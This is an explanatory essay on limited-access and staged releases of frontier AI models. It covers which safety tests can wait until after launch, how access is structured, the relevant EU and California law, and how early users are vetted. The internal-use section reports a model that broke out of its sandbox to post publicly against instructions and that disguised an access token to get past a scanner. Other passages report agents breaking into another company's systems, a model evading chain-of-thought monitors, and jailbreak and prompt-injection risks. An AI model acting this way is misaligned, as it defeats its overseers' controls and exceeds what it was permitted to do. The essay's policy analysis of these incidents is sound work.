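# Limited-access releases of frontier AI models with outside testing after launch

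## What a limited-access release is and where the practice came from

In a limited-access release, a company makes an artificial intelligence model available to a restricted group of outside users before releasing it more widely. Companies do this mostly with frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The first group may include only about twenty organisations. If nothing goes badly wrong, the company gives more people access, up to a wide release, when the general public or any paying customer can use the model.

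Companies stagger access partly because testing is slow. Red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, may alone take several experts hundreds of hours, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, estimates that research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

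Delaying a release also has drawbacks. The first reason OpenAI (2020) gave for selling access to its language model GPT-3 instead of publishing it was that the income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. When a model can find security flaws, delay also keeps it from the people who defend computer systems. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports Google's claim that its Argon model found a critical vulnerability in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed, although Google neither named the software nor said whether anyone had patched it.

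A limited release lets some people start using a model while testing continues. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, Google first limited Argon to a small batch of testers, trusted partners and government work while it continued testing, then opened the model to paying customers two weeks later. Two weeks is at the very bottom of Solaiman's range. Any slow research on Argon was either done before the launch or, if anyone had begun it, still unfinished when access widened.

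### The forms it takes

Companies use the terms "preview", "beta", "limited access programme" and "phased rollout" more or less interchangeably, so readers can't tell from the name what a company is restricting.

A trusted-tester programme restricts who can use the model. The company selects or vets its early users (the people and organisations admitted during the limited stage, who mainly use the model for their own work) and expects feedback from them. Companies apply the label "trusted" to very different relationships. *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* (Android Authority) describes the Gemini App Trusted Tester Program, which recruits "power users" who enjoy trying unreleased features. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) also calls the partners in Google's Fairwind Program "trusted"; they and governments get its cyber defence tools. OpenAI's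 "small group of trusted partners" for GPT-5.6 (quoted in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, Moon, 2026) consisted of about 20 organisations that the US government had approved, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026).

With API-only access, customers can use a model only through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends requests to the company's servers and receives answers, while the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on those servers. This restricts how customers reach the model but does not by itself make a release limited, because an API can serve twenty customers or twenty million. OpenAI ran GPT-3 through an API for a private beta in 2020 and kept using the API when it removed the waiting list the following year.

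A company can limit access by starting with a small number of users and adding more gradually. OpenAI did this with its image generator DALL·E 2, as described in its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). It began in March 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, was adding 1,000 people a week by April, and brought in more than a million over the summer after introducing pricing. It dropped the waiting list in September, when over 1.5 million people were making more than two million images a day. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that gradual growth improves safety because it gives the developer time to watch for problems, lets it update or shut down every running copy with little disruption, and may reduce the number of people harmed by a flaw that gets through. However, gradual growth alone does not show that safety evidence set the pace, since a company short of computing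 capacity might grow in much the same way. For safety evidence to set the pace, the company needs gates, which are decision points at which it requires stated evidence before widening access.

Finally, a company can release a model widely but hold back certain capabilities. Argon has been available on these terms since 13 October 2026, when Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Digital Trends notes that people on the free plan still had to wait, but any paying customer could use it. A version with specialised cybersecurity capabilities remained reserved for vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. The practice is older than frontier models. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, cites a Google image-recognition service that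 recognised only the faces of certain celebrities, and only for customers Google had approved to use the feature. A company can also take the weaker approach of leaving the capability in place and forbidding certain uses by contract, which works to the extent that customers keep to the terms or the company catches those who don't.

Real releases combine these forms. In November 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to select customers within one access tier, a level of permission that determines which capabilities a user can access. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* adds that OpenAI planned to extend the model to every approved customer in that tier over the following weeks. This release limited both who could use the model and how many, and even the planned expansion would not open it to the public.

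### Why a company can end API access but cannot recall weights

Most of the safety case for limited access depends on being able to reverse a decision. Shevlane explains this by describing a trained model as both information and a tool. The model is a file that anyone who has it can inspect, copy and share, and when run on suitable hardware it is a tool that writes text or sorts images. A developer who publishes the file gives away both, while one who keeps the file and answers requests from its own servers lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this second kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

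Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can require users to log in, monitor their requests, limit how many they make, block accounts, or withdraw a capability from everyone at once. It can also tighten its safeguards, the measures that block or detect harmful use or behaviour, without anyone's cooperation. The developer has none of these controls over a copy of the weights running on someone else's computer. The holder can retrain that copy to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer will not see it happen. Shevlane adds that a recipient can always pass the file to others, so choosing the first recipients carefully does little to control who ends up with it.

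A developer that lets people download a model's weights can still partly limit access by requiring a signed agreement before each download or issuing software keys that expire, but these measures are weak. Solaiman judges restricted downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism, though still a barrier of sorts, and gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. In 2022 the company offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days into the hosted stage. Gipiškis and colleagues note that such a leak becomes more likely and harder to trace as more people have a copy.

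API access is easier to end, but ending it only stops future use. The company cannot retrieve a working exploit that a customer saved last week. Users can share passwords or screens with people the company never vetted. They can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. OpenAI listed distillation among the kinds of misuse it was seeing more of when it launched GPT-6 Cyber. A rival may also release an equally capable model with no restrictions, in which case, as Gipiškis and colleagues point out, malicious users can switch to it. Most importantly, a company must notice misuse before it can cut off the person responsible.

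### Early users and outside testers

For safety evidence, an outside tester is a person or body independent of the developer whose task is to evaluate the model, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator. The people who give Google feedback on Gemini app features before launch are also called testers, but they are early users. A programme that admits only early users has no outside testers, however many people it admits.

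Help Net Security reports that Google was adjusting its guardrails for Argon with feedback from early testers, and separately that internal and external red teams had tested the safeguards. An early tester, such as a security engineer, will report a safeguard that blocks legitimate work because it delays her, but she has little reason to check whether the model would also help someone trying to poison people. Feedback from early testers therefore probably favours loosening safeguards, and somebody else has to look for requests that the model should have refused.

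In 2020, OpenAI similarly ran a private beta for GPT-3 that included companies such as Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit, and a separate academic programme that let outside researchers study potential misuse. Tens of thousands of people applied to the academic programme, and OpenAI said it was starting with a very limited number. The same organisation can be in both groups, as was the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers study extremism.

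*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6. Such approvals are judgements about the customers, and they do not show whether anyone in government also examined the model.

### From larger weights to more users

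The practice began with limits on publishing a model's weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but at first withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation or automated abuse. It released four sizes of the model over nine months, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls a "staged release". The version with 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

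OpenAI reasoned that larger models write more convincingly, so it could publish a small one, study how people used it, and apply the findings when deciding what to do with the next. The interval also gave other researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it read. Meanwhile, OpenAI arranged for four universities and institutes to study the model, giving them a copy under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure interface to the larger versions, or both. Cornell University looked at how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute at use by extremists, the University of Oregon at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin at whether software can detect the output. OpenAI gave access to these outside testers but not to early customers, which is nearly the reverse of a modern preview. The testers were not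 entirely independent, since researchers from Cornell and Middlebury co-wrote OpenAI's report.

OpenAI could not undo any step of GPT-2's staged release. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller one, motivated people could replicate the results even if it withheld the rest. One group of students published a similar model before the staged release was complete. Shevlane later classed GPT-2 as "selective disclosure" and found that limiting the model's size was a very imprecise control, because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless uses.

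When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and staged access instead, starting with a private beta. It reviewed each proposed application before it could go live and said it would end access for uses such as harassment and spam. It argued that since nobody could predict all the uses, it felt safer to start small and "broaden access over time" than to publish something it could not adjust afterwards. OpenAI (2021) credited progress with its safeguards when it removed the waiting list after 17 months.

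In 2022, Shevlane set out the theory of structured access, which he defined as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system that prevents harmful use and stops the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. He called for "use controls" on who may do what, with further controls to prevent their removal, and cited the GPT-3 API as an early example. To the objection that this concentrates power in the developer's hands, he replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that publishing weights gives each user freedom to act without giving the public any say over how others use the technology. His reply is reasonable but limited, because it relies on institutions that barely existed when he wrote.

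A year later Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, who had since moved to the AI company Hugging Face, set out the options as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make outside research easier and control harder. The second level doesn't quite fit with the others, because it describes how access changes over time rather than the access available at one point. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and ended up downloadable.

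That awkwardness reflects a change in what "staged release" means. In 2019, OpenAI published a larger model at each stage, and anyone could download it. In the releases of 2026, more people get access at each stage to more or less the same model, apart from adjustments to its safeguards. (Some writers use the term for a hybrid, in which the developer offers API access first and publishes weights once it is confident.) The 2026 approach has the great advantage that the company can return to a smaller group of users. It also changes what the company has to infer from the evidence. OpenAI had to guess from the public's use of a weak model how a stronger one would behave. A company running a preview today can observe the model it means to release, but only with users it picked because they seemed unlikely to misuse it, so it has to guess what everyone else will do.

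OpenAI's previews of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Cyber, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Google's Fairwind Program are all of this newer kind. Each raises the questions of what the early users are exposed to and what anyone learns from giving them access.

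## Deciding which tests can wait until after launch

Before a limited release, a company has to divide its planned tests into those that must finish before anyone outside gets the model and those that can run while early users are already working with it. It can do this by asking four questions about each test:

- Could anyone undo the harm that the test looks for?
- Could the people in the first group cause that harm, or suffer it?
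- Would monitoring catch the harm in time to stop it?
- Does the test need real use at all, or can testers run it beforehand?

Most of these questions concern features that generally make a risk serious. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with European law, treats a risk as more worrying if it is hard to reverse, if it moves faster than the measures against it, if it grows with the number of people a model reaches, or if a few people can set it off. Keeping the first group of users small offers little protection when a few people are enough to cause a disaster.

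A test for a mild harm can wait until after launch if there is one reason to think waiting is safe. For example, a company can learn from its customers that a model sometimes formats spreadsheets badly. One such reason is not enough for a grave harm, because it rests on an estimate that may be wrong. A test for a grave harm should finish before launch if testers can run it without real users. If it needs real users, the company has to limit the harm in some other way or not release the model.

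Asking whether a test depends on real use also helps distinguish two reasons for postponing it. Some evidence doesn't exist until people use the model, so the company has to wait for it. In other cases, the company could have gathered the evidence before launch but postponed the test to save time.

The answers hold only for a particular group of users. A test that could wait while twenty security firms had the model may be overdue by the time a million students get it. The four questions are also only useful if "we don't know" counts as a reason to finish the test before launch. In 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised an OpenAI post on safety, arguing that it pushed the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under that default almost any test could wait, since an unfinished test has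 not produced incontrovertible evidence.

### Applying the questions

Tests for severe misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, should come before any outside use, because the resulting deaths can't be reversed. Vetting makes it less likely that an early user means harm, but it takes only one malicious user, or one person with a stolen password, to cause that harm.

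Testers can also find out whether a model is able to turn software flaws into working attacks before it has any customers. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for this ability before releasing it in September 2026, and the model got a perfect score on a public benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company worried the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, also before release, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

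The search for new jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, has no natural end. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring outside the model would have to stop the rest, about one request in twelve. A company that waited until no jailbreak worked would never launch. It can reasonably continue the search after launch, as long as it knows beforehand roughly how often all the safeguards together fail.

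A developer should test its security against theft of the model weights before it has a model worth stealing. A thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist, whoever the first customers are, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice* agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or delete them. They keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypt the files, and set alerts for copying to devices they don't manage.

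OpenAI had to tighten its controls during Astra's development. In August 2026 it concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High" for cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and a pause on any internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls. Launch does add one risk similar to theft, which is distillation. Distillation usually takes many requests, so the company can keep testing its usage limits and detection during the limited-access stage.

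Unauthorised actions by the model are harder to sort. OpenAI distinguishes them from misuse because a capable model could do damage "even in the absence of a malicious user", so choosing trustworthy users does not help much. Testers can look for some of this behaviour in simulation. OpenAI built one such simulation after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. It gave models the hardest tasks from that evaluation, with decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

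If monitoring were good enough, the company could leave more of these tests until after launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all of Astra's outside work that involves tools. But Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers, which monitors read) and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol when nobody is pushing it to. Even so, the company has less reason to rely on monitoring than it had with the previous model, which is an argument for doing more of the testing before launch.

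In a prompt injection attack, a stranger hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The early user is the victim, and the attacker needs no access to the model. Vetting the first users therefore doesn't keep attackers out, and large companies with valuable files may attract more of them. Whether the damage can be undone depends on what the model can do, since a user can discard a bad summary but can't take back a confidential document that the model has sent.

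Testers can write their own web pages and emails containing hidden instructions, so the basic test for prompt injection doesn't require real use. It can also be quick. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a red team spent two weeks on prompt injection before the launch of GPT-5. The company can postpone tests of tools that it has not yet switched on. For example, if the model cannot make payments during the limited release, the company can wait to test whether a hidden instruction could trigger one.

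Most research on slow effects on users has to wait until after launch. People who rely on a model for a year might lose skills or become attached to it in a way that harms them, and no test before launch can measure a year of use. These harms build gradually, which usually leaves time to act, although a company cannot count on that for a user who is already in crisis. Server logs are a poor way to detect the harms because they record what users type, not how the rest of their lives are going. If the worry is about lonely teenagers, a limited release to engineers at twenty companies also provides the wrong people to study. Researchers still need to survey people before they start using the model so that they can tell later whether those people have changed.

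### How much time a limited release saves

Suppose four tests start together and take two, three, eight and twelve weeks. If all four must finish before anyone outside uses the model, the developer can't launch for twelve weeks. If the answers to the questions above show that only the two shortest tests must come first, early users can start after three weeks.

| Tests that must finish before limited release | Tests that must finish before wide release | Limited release | Wide release |
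|---|---|---|---|
| All four | All four | Week 12 | Week 12 |
| Two-week and three-week | All four | Week 3 | Week 12 |
| Two-week and three-week | All except the twelve-week test | Week 3 | Week 8 |
| Two-week and three-week | All four, where the twelve-week test needs real users | Week 3 | Week 15 |

Staging the release gives early users access nine weeks sooner, but the public gets the model no sooner unless the company also requires fewer tests to finish before wide release. If it stops waiting for the twelve-week test, the public gets the model in week 8, four weeks before that test's result is known. That may be a sensible choice, but the public's earlier access comes from dropping a requirement, not from staging. A company that promises faster access for everyone should name the test it has decided not to wait for.

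Staging can even delay the wide release. If the twelve-week test needs real users, it cannot begin until week 3 and ends in week 15. The wide release then comes three weeks later, but the company gets evidence it could not have had otherwise.

The table also applies only if the tests find nothing wrong. If the eight-week test finds a serious flaw, and the company takes two weeks to repair it and then repeats the test, the new result arrives in week 18. Early users get the model in week 3, so they will have been exposed to the flaw for five weeks when the first test finds it. A plan that lets tests wait should include an estimate of the harm the flaw could do in those five weeks.

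Real tests often get less time than this. Samwald and colleagues consider "at least 20 business days", or four working weeks, appropriate for most of the risks and evaluation methods their code covers. By that standard, even the three-week test in the example is too short, and limited release would move to week 4.

Miclchen collected the testing periods that companies and outside testers have disclosed. The research was done with an AI model and spot-checked, so individual figures may contain errors. The non-profit evaluator METR had seven days with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025. It spent three weeks on GPT-5 later that year, the longest recent period on the list. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days and its American counterpart had a week. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment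 of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

The Apollo case shows that a test can end up after the launch without anybody deciding to put it there. The company sets a date, the tester cannot finish by then, and the model comes out. At least with GPT-4o, OpenAI's red-teamers, who started in early March 2024, kept testing until late June, about six weeks after the model's public launch on 13 May.

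### Internal use as the first stage

A company's own staff are usually the first people to use a new model. The company can treat this internal use as a stage of the release, with tests to run before it starts and conditions to meet before the next stage. The model gets real use, the staff work near the people who can fix it, and the company can halt internal use within an afternoon.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of such a stage. The company had given some of its staff a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture two months earlier. According to OpenAI, the model then did things that none of the company's existing tests had caught. It worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep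 a model's actions from reaching anything else. Earlier models would give up when they ran into the sandbox's limits, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, staff asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task with a public leaderboard, and to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The leaderboard's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that stored them. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces, and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

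OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because each step of the token trick could look harmless by itself. Then it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The company restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

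This is good evidence that limited use can reveal problems that tests miss and change what a company does. All of it comes from OpenAI, which concluded from it that its own policy of "iterative deployment" works, and no outsider has confirmed that the cases described as low-severity were minor. But OpenAI was reporting its own failures, in enough detail to embarrass itself, and it stopped using the model.

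The same episode shows that internal use can have consequences outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other people working on the leaderboard had already read it, and several later record-setting entries used the method. That leak revealed a useful technique and harmed nobody. The break-in at Hugging Face was worse, and it happened while the models were taking a test, before any ordinary use. So a company has to ask the four questions about testing itself as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

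By the time of Astra, OpenAI also required a test before internal use. Its safety overview lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that staff do not get the model until OpenAI has evaluated how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back a large training run for future Astra versions until 28 August.

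Such pauses also slow safety research, which uses the same machines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of jobs stayed paused while OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, giving priority to its safety and alignment work. In the earlier example, a gate before internal use adds time before week 0, and a company that counts its testing from the first day of outside access will leave that time out.

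### Whether staging is superfluous

One argument against staged release is that it may add little if a company already has strong protections in place. These would include testing thorough enough to bring out any dangerous ability, with a margin for anything missed, and safeguards that hold up against determined attackers. The company would also monitor what people ask for and any data they use to retrain the model. It could then release a safe model to everyone at once, and perhaps should not give an unsafe one even to a small group of companies. Most new models are also only a little better than those already on sale, so there is not much need to introduce them gradually.

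Companies are not yet doing all those things well. OpenAI has more experience of such testing than almost any other company, yet its July account describes tests that missed serious misbehaviour. Astra's figures show that its refusals fail about one time in twelve under attack and that it can sometimes hide from its monitors. The argument about small steps is also weaker than it was. When no model was near a dangerous threshold, a small gain in ability made little difference to what an attacker could do. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level, and near such a threshold even a modest improvement can matter.

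If staged release is most valuable when a company's tests and monitoring are weak, then it is most valuable to the companies least able to learn from it. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous may also misjudge which tests can wait, and miss the warning signs once people are using it. Having few users partly offsets this problem, because a team can look closely at what twenty customers are doing even if it could never read the conversations of ten million. The company can also leave out the features that add most to the danger, such as fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain the model, and powerful scaffolding, the software that lets a model take many steps with tools. If the company neither watches its users closely nor leaves out these features, the limited stage only delays the wider release.

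### When legal duties begin

If the law requires a test by a certain point, a company cannot legally postpone it beyond then. The relevant laws impose their duties at different points, and none of them uses the phrase "limited release".

In the European Union, most duties begin with "placing on the market". *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines this as the first time a provider makes a model available on the Union market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts availability through an API, a download or a cloud service. The law firm Freshfields, drawing on the Commission's examples, adds a copy on a customer's own computers. None of these sources sets a minimum number of customers, so a preview for a handful of European companies would very probably count, and the duties would begin at the limited release. A preview that admitted only American companies might not count, which gives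 a developer a reason to leave Europeans out of the first group.

The Commission goes further and includes some internal use, where a company needs the model to provide a service to others or where using the model affects people's rights in the Union. But a passage of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. Lending a model to an outside tester seems closer to research than to supply, though the definition does not mention testers. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such points, but the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

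Under the Code of Practice, signatories carry out a full assessment of a model's systemic risks, those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, before placing it on the market, and they proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. The code names four such risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, alongside filtering and trained refusals. A developer can therefore argue that a risk is acceptable because only vetted users will have the model, but it has to make that argument as part of the assessment and cannot use the limited stage to put the assessment off.

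Some of the paperwork can come later. If the EU's AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may submit its full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

The code is less strict about the move from limited to wide release. If a developer deliberately changes the model, for example by retraining it to refuse less, it must finish a new assessment before the changed version goes on the market. If the model stays the same but its use changes materially, the developer need only update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". Adding a million users to an unchanged model seems to fall under this looser rule, which is a gap because it is recognised elsewhere in the code that some risks grow as a model reaches more people.

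California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, distinguishes early users from testers more clearly. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text published in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Giving a bank the model for its own work therefore counts as deployment, but giving it to a government institute only for testing does not. Trusted testers who do their own work and also send the developer feedback are harder to classify, because the answer depends on the primary purpose of their access. A developer who wanted to put off the duties that come with deployment would have an incentive to describe a commercial preview as an evaluation.

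SB 53 requires developers to disclose information when they deploy a model, but it doesn't require any particular test. The developer must publish a report on the model before or at the same time as deploying it. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could satisfy this part of the law after running only a few tests, as long as it accurately disclosed how few it had run.

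SB 53 also covers internal use. Large developers must explain how they review their assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and must normally send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use every three months. A lot can happen in that time, as OpenAI's July account shows, but the law at least treats internal use as a stage with its own risks.

The US federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to design a framework for developers to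 give the government early access. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licensing. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, still saw an informal licensing regime emerging, because OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had cleared before the framework existed.

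Accounts of the order differ on when the government gets its access of up to 30 days. Roytburg and Nolan place it before "broader release", while Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* places it before release to trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) agrees with Taft, and adds that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

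In the example with four tests, suppose the government takes its full 30 days and starts when the tests do. If the period only has to end before wide release, it causes no delay, because wide release isn't until week 12. If it has to end before trusted partners get the model, limited release moves from week 3 to just after week 4. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would not have delayed limited release. With the draft's 90 days, the first partners would have received the model near the end of week 13, after all four tests had finished.

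## Choosing the first users and what they can do

Once a model has passed the tests that can't wait until after launch, the company has to decide how many people to admit, who picks them, how to vet them, what the model will do for them, and how tightly to restrict their use. Most choices that make the first group safer also make it less like the public. For example, a penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission, has a reputation to lose and probably won't use the model to attack a hospital. But she also won't use it in some of the ways the public would, such as asking about chest pains or having it write homework.

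The most detailed examples from 2026 come from cybersecurity, where the same skill helps a defender repair a flaw and an attacker exploit it.

### How many users

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave organisations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, in over 15 countries and in industries that the first group had largely lacked, such as power, water and healthcare. Google's Fairwind Program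 was bigger from the start, with more than 650 partners when Flynn announced it on 2 September.

These figures count organisations, and a single organisation may give many people access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through the first 40 companies, and that this made a leak almost inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*).

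A simple calculation supports his view. Suppose each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, through carelessness or on purpose. With 50 people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With 2,000 people, it is about 86%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but even at half that rate, the chance of a leak among 2,000 people would be about 63%.

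Anthropic now limits users as well as organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allows each organisation up to 75 users in one of its access tiers and 25 in the most permissive. An organisation that exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace there until it is back within the limit. Even with these limits, 200 organisations with 25 users each would give 5,000 people access.

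A larger group gives the company more chances to see a rare failure, especially if the added users do different work from the first ones. If the first 50 users are software companies, another 150 would mostly repeat what they did, but a water utility may use the model on old industrial equipment that nobody at a software company has worked with.

### Who picks them

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself. It picked the June group because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible for reducing harm quickly, but it is a poor way to find out how a model behaves with ordinary users, because organisations that important tend to have large security departments.

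Outsiders couldn't easily check Anthropic's choices. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) notes that nobody outside had a full list of members. It also relays a report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical US systems, had not received the model, although the National Security Agency was already using it. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Lobbying tends to favour applicants who already know someone at the company.

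Individuals, companies and governments can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It warns that buying its products does not guarantee approval. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, so in practice an organisation that uses a rival's cloud has to become a Google customer first.

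Governments increasingly help decide who gets access. Anthropic and the US government now jointly review every applicant for Anthropic's most permissive tier. Earlier in the year, the government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A water company in another country could therefore meet all of Anthropic's conditions and still lose access because of a US government decision.

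### What vetting can establish

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older verification programme and created three tiers of access. Defense Access is the easiest to get. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration number and declares that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords that let software reach the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to reply within two days.

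For Red Team Access, which covers authorised attacks, Anthropic also wants evidence of past work. An established testing firm needs only one credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and show a redacted report, contract or client reference from the last 12 months. All applicants for this tier declare that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic aims to review applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

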